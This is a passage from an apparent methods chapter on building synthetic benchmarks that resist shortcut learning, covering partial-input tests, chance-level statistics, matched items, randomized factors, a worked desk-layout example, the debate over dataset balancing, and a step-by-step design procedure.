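Edits like this and rebalanced test sets, such as the logic problems in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, require the designer to know the clue already. Testing on items from a second sampler doesn't require that knowledge, and it revealed BERT's failure on logic problems before anyone had identified all the features involved. But performance can drop on the second sampler's items for several reasons, including that the items are harder.

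Selecting items on which a shortcut fails has the same disadvantage. Dancette and colleagues collected 63,298 VQA v2 questions for which every matching shortcut rule gave the wrong answer. Models that scored 56% to 68% overall scored about 29 points lower on these questions, but the questions also have less common answers and may simply be harder.

The models' wrong answers are better evidence. One rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It applied to 55 validation questions and was wrong on about 7 of them. Two models that receive the image answered "surfing" on all 55, while a question-only model gave that answer on 24% of them. Unless some of those 7 labels were mistaken, the image models were following the same pattern as the rule. But the team picked this rule from a very large number because it closely matched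 the models' answers, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

### Judging the size of an effect

A blind model can also beat chance by luck. If it guesses on n independent items and is right with probability p on each, its accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 1,000 items with eight options each, this is

√(0.125 × 0.875/1,000) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 points. Random guessing therefore scores between about 10.5% and 14.5% in 95% of tests. A score of 14% or more happens by luck about 8% of the time, and a score of 15% or more about 1% of the time.

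A test of this size can miss a blind model that does only slightly better than guessing. Suppose the designer treats any score above 14.2% as a warning, a level that guessing exceeds about 5% of the time. The test will flag a blind model whose true accuracy is 15% about three times out of four, but it will miss one whose true accuracy is 14% more than half the time.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. With 100,000 items, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so a score of 13% is almost certainly above a chance rate of 12.5%, but the pattern behind it raises the score by only half a point.

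The same excess over chance can also come from different flaws. If a model knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/8. If it scores 20%, s is about 8.6%, so deleting 86 of the 1,000 items might fix the benchmark. But a model that can rule out three of the eight options on every item also scores 20%. In that case every item has the flaw, and the designer has to change how the generator makes the options.

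Repeating the test helps to separate these cases from luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, ran its blind model three times on 522 tasks. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. A model guessing at random on two-way questions would pass seven in eight at least once and one in eight all three times, so it would pass about 10 of the 67 every time. The actual number was lower, so the model wasn't reliably solving some fixed group of tasks.

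The true uncertainty can be larger than the formula gives, because items from the same template aren't independent and training adds variation of its own. For example, the Stress-Test's gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different fold assignments. Trying many blind models also makes a false alarm more likely. If a designer tests 20 independent ones on a sound benchmark, the chance that at least one exceeds the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Choosing the best model on one half of the items and testing it on the other half avoids this.

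## Designing generators that resist shortcuts

A partial-input test can reveal a pattern, but the designer still has to remove it. Designers in the cases so far used six techniques, each suited to a different kind of pattern.

| Technique | What it removes | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing answers within groups | A usual answer for each kind of question | Many discarded items | Clues finer than the groups |
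| Symmetric distractors | A correct option that stands out from the others | More credit for solving only some of the rules | Values that are correct more often than others |
| Rejecting degenerate items | Phrases that a model can ignore | A check of every item against its scene | Phrases that happen not to matter in one picture |
| Several samplers | Reliance on one program's frequencies | Writing and checking more code | Patterns that all the samplers share |
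| Template splits | Credit for a separate rule per template | Few independent test cases | Patterns from code that all templates use |
| Pruning after generation | Items that a blind model learns to answer | Lost items and a changed mix of questions | Clues that need the image, and any that the blind model missed |

Template splits and extra samplers change how much a model gains from learning a pattern, but they don't remove the pattern from any single item. Pruning, as in VSI-Bench-Debiased, removes exploitable items from the test set but leaves the generator unchanged, so models can still learn the pattern from new training items made by the same program.

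Rejecting degenerate items changes how often each answer occurs, so a designer who balances the answers before this step has to balance them again.

Deleting items quickly becomes impractical, because the work of balancing several features together grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. Symmetric distractors, as in I-RAVEN, avoid this problem because the generator builds the symmetry into each item. Designers can apply the same idea to whole items.

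### Matched items

Matched items look alike but have different answers. *IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) uses them to test whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. The approach comes from experiments with infants, which measure surprise by how long a child looks at an event.

In one type of set, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops again. Combining two beginnings with two endings gives four videos. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos (1 to 1 and 2 to 2) and changes in the two impossible ones (1 to 2 and 2 to 1). Together, the two possible videos contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, so a model that judges each frame separately, or receives only the beginning or only the ending, can't beat chance.

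A model could still compare the first frame with the last and ignore everything in between. To prevent this, the impossible videos in some sets contain two violations that cancel out, such as an object that appears behind the screen and later vanishes. These videos therefore begin and end with the same number of objects as the possible ones.

The scoring also uses the matching. A model gives each video a plausibility score, and it gets a set right if the two possible videos have a higher total score than the two impossible ones. If a model gives low scores to all crowded scenes, this lowers all four scores in a set equally. If it scores only the ending, the two totals are equal.

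*IntPhys 2*, a later version, also comes in sets of four. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a stricter scoring rule for it that requires both possible videos to score higher than both impossible ones. Readers need to know which rule was used to interpret a score, because random scores satisfy the first rule half the time but the stricter one only a sixth of the time. There are six equally likely ways to choose the top two of four videos, and only one satisfies the stricter rule.

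Matching protects the test, but a model could still learn a flaw from labelled training videos. Riochet and colleagues provided 15,000 training videos, all showing possible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* explains that if the training set included impossible videos, a model might learn to recognise them by some feature unrelated to physics.

The way a program makes the matched items can also leave a trace. If it cuts two recordings together to make an impossible video but leaves the possible ones uncut, a model can identify the impossible videos by the cut. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) notes that *IntPhys 2* avoids such traces by generating all its videos in a simulation engine.

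For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) rendered a few scenes three times, with small differences such as moving clouds. If a model's scores vary as much between these copies as between possible and impossible events, the model is probably reacting to noise.

V-JEPA, a network that predicts missing parts of videos, scored 98.3% on the original *IntPhys* benchmark but 54.7% on the held-out part of *IntPhys 2*, where guessing gives 50% and people scored 92.4%. A shortcut in the original could explain the drop, but so could the new videos' moving cameras, more realistic scenes and longer periods in which objects are out of view.

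Matched items are hard to make from real photographs. Hudson and Manning report that the pairing of pictures in VQA 2.0 left out 29% of the questions. A generator that controls the whole scene can make a complete set every time.

### Randomizing what shouldn't matter

A designer can also vary a factor at random so that it no longer predicts the answer. The game CoinRun shows what can happen when a designer doesn't. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether trained agents could handle new levels. A generator builds each level from a seed, with the agent's character at the far left, a coin at the far right and obstacles in between. The agent gets a reward only for reaching the coin.

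In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. Training on more of these levels can't separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separated them by moving the coin to a random place after training. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

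An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

The remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find it elsewhere. Apparently the training levels don't have to include every position, as long as an agent that simply runs to the end often misses the coin.

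Randomizing a factor is easier than matching, but it balances the factor only on average, while matching balances it exactly. In a test of 1,000 yes/no items, a random two-way factor agrees with the answer 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the program varies many factors, a few will predict the answer slightly by luck.

Real images limit both methods because a designer can't rearrange the objects in a photograph. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer to the camera, Brown and colleagues found that books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. A program that renders its own scenes can put either object in front.

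### A worked design

Suppose a designer wants to test whether a model can compare the positions of two objects. Each picture shows a desk with five places in a row, numbered from left to right. To make the desks look natural, the generator puts the lamp in places 1 to 4 and the mug in places 2 to 5. They can't share a place, which leaves 13 possible arrangements. For each item, the generator picks one arrangement and one of two questions at random. The table shows how many of each answer to expect in 1,300 items.

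| Question | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the lamp left of the mug?" | 500 | 150 |
| "Is the mug left of the lamp?" | 150 | 500 |
| Both | 650 | 650 |

The answers are evenly split overall, so checking the totals reveals no problem. The designer then trains a question-only model on separate items from the generator. It scores 1,000/1,300, or 77%, by answering as if the lamp were always on the left. An image-only model scores 50%, because each picture is equally likely to come with either question.

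To fix this, the designer has the generator first pick a question and an answer, both uniformly at random. For a "yes" item, it draws natural desks until one fits the question. For a "no" item, it does the same and then swaps the lamp and the mug. Each question now has as many "yes" answers as "no" answers, so the question-only model's accuracy falls to 50%.

But when the designer runs the image-only test again, the score has risen from 50% to 85%. The table shows why, for 1,200 items.

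| Picture | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp in place 1 or mug in place 5 | 210 | 0 |
| Lamp in place 5 or mug in place 1 | 0 | 210 |
| Both in places 2 to 4, lamp on the left | 90 | 300 |
| Both in places 2 to 4, mug on the left | 300 | 90 |

A natural desk never has the lamp in place 5, so a lamp there means the program swapped the objects. It swaps them only for "no" items, so the answer must be "no". Choosing the more common answer in each row gets 210 + 210 + 300 + 300 = 1,020 items right. This is 85% of the items, compared with 77% for the shortcut that the repair removed.

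When a program treats items differently depending on their answers, the treatment itself can become a clue. Pruning has a similar risk, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't repeat their Test-set Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, the pruned version of VSI-Bench. The designer therefore has to repeat every test after every change, including tests that the generator passed before. This need not take long, since the Stress-Test took about 36 minutes on the full VSI-Bench with one graphics processor.

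A better repair uses matched items. The generator draws a natural desk, makes a copy with the lamp and mug swapped, and asks both questions about both pictures. Each question and each picture then has one "yes" and one "no" in every set of four, so neither a question-only nor an image-only model can beat 50% accuracy.

A third test gives the model the question and the lamp's position but hides the rest of the row. The model scores 21/26, or 81%, because a lamp near the left end is usually left of the mug. A model could therefore do well without comparing the two objects.

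The designer can weaken this clue by always putting the lamp and mug next to each other. If every neighbouring pair of places is equally likely, the lamp's position reveals the answer only when it is at an end of the row. With n places, the best score is

1/2 + 1/(2(n − 1)),

which is 62.5% for 5 places and 52.5% for 21. But the test no longer includes objects that are far apart.

No finite row removes the clue completely, because an object in the leftmost place the generator uses must be left of the other one. Like the number of rules in a logic problem, this clue comes from the task itself, so the designer has to decide how much of it to accept.

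### How far to balance

Researchers disagree about how far designers should go in removing such correlations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. For example, the word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. A test of whether a model understands reviews should therefore include "amazing" equally often in positive and negative ones.

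They also explain why collecting more data doesn't help. Suppose a person writing reviews discards a share r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive then becomes

1/(2 − r),

however many reviews the person writes. If r is 0.1, this is 52.6%. To test whether such a share differs from 50% by more than chance, they use

z = (p − 0.5)/√(0.25/n),

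where p is the observed share and n is the number of reviews with the word. With 100 reviews, z is about 0.5, which is easily due to luck. With 10,000, it is about 5.3, which is not. Larger data sets therefore have more detectable artifacts.

One remedy they analyse is editing existing items, and they conclude that the edits should change the label about half the time. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts, edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, and almost all the correlations between single words and labels disappeared from the edited items. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before. If an editor makes a review negative by replacing "amazing" with "terrible", the new word predicts the label just as well as the old one did.

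This advice does not conflict with using matched items, even though the swap always changes the answer. The result behind it concerns edited items alone, whereas a matched set keeps the original alongside the copy. Swapping a lamp and a mug also introduces no new object that could reveal the answer.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words isn't enough. In one of their examples, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It would then get "not very good" wrong, because the phrase contains "very good". Removing all such clues would require balancing pairs of words, then longer combinations.

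If designers keep balancing, they eventually remove what the model is supposed to learn. In the desk test, the answer depends on the question together with the order of the objects. To balance that combination, designers would have to mark "no" as the correct answer to "Is the lamp left of the mug?" in half the pictures with the lamp on the left. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any amount of balancing can remove every spurious correlation and still leave something to learn.

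They also argue that some correlations are useful knowledge. People rarely state everything they mean, so a reader with no other information should assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra. A model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn such defaults. They make an exception for social biases, such as links between jobs and gender. They also agree that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve performance on new data.

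The argument about useful knowledge mainly concerns training data. Both it and Hudson and Manning's defence of educated guesses are much weaker for a test whose items contain all the information needed to answer them. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves recommend replacing large training sets with large test sets.

Their point about combinations does apply to generated tests. A designer can't balance every combination of features, so they have to decide which ones are part of the skill being tested and which shouldn't predict the answer. Gardner and colleagues' rule is a useful default for single words, but the lamp's position shows that even a simple correlation can be impossible to remove completely.

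### A procedure for designers

1. Write down the skill and the parts of an item that shouldn't be enough to answer it. For the desk test, these are the question alone, the picture alone, and the question with only one of the objects.

2. List the factors that shouldn't affect the answer, such as lighting, object type and position in the level. Build matched sets where possible, and vary the remaining factors independently of the answer.

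3. Generate the items, reject ill-posed and degenerate ones, and only then balance the answers. Make any multiple-choice options symmetric.

4. Count the answers for each template and each slot value. Calculate the score from always giving each template's most common answer, and use it as a baseline alongside chance.

5. Train a partial-input model for each part listed in step 1, using separate items from the generator. Then cross-validate a blind model within the test set itself, once with random folds and once with folds grouped by scene. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting both. On VSI-Bench, grouping by scene lowered their random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, but their language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. If the blind model uses hand-made features, shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and check that none of its features change. A feature that changes is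 leaking the answer.

6. Choose in advance how far above the baseline a partial-input score may be. If a score is higher, fix the generator, make new items and repeat steps 3 to 5. Prune only if the generator can't be fixed, for example because the images are photographs.

7. Divide the items so that no scene appears in both training and test sets, and hold out some templates whose operations all occur in training. Write a second sampler and use it only for a final check, because a sampler that has guided the repairs is no longer an independent test.

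8. Publish the generator's code and version, the seeds for the public items, the number of items rejected at each step and the exact rules for the splits. Include the score of every partial-input model, even those at chance, with its training data and the baseline. State any clue that remains, such as the 62.5% from the lamp's position in a row of five.

9. Keep the answers to a final test set private. Riochet and colleagues released the code for their training videos but scored the test through a submission site, and Bordes and colleagues released their held-out videos without labels. Published code lets outsiders find flaws that the designer missed, but it also lets developers train on unlimited new items, so ask anyone who submits a score to report whether their model trained on the generator's output.
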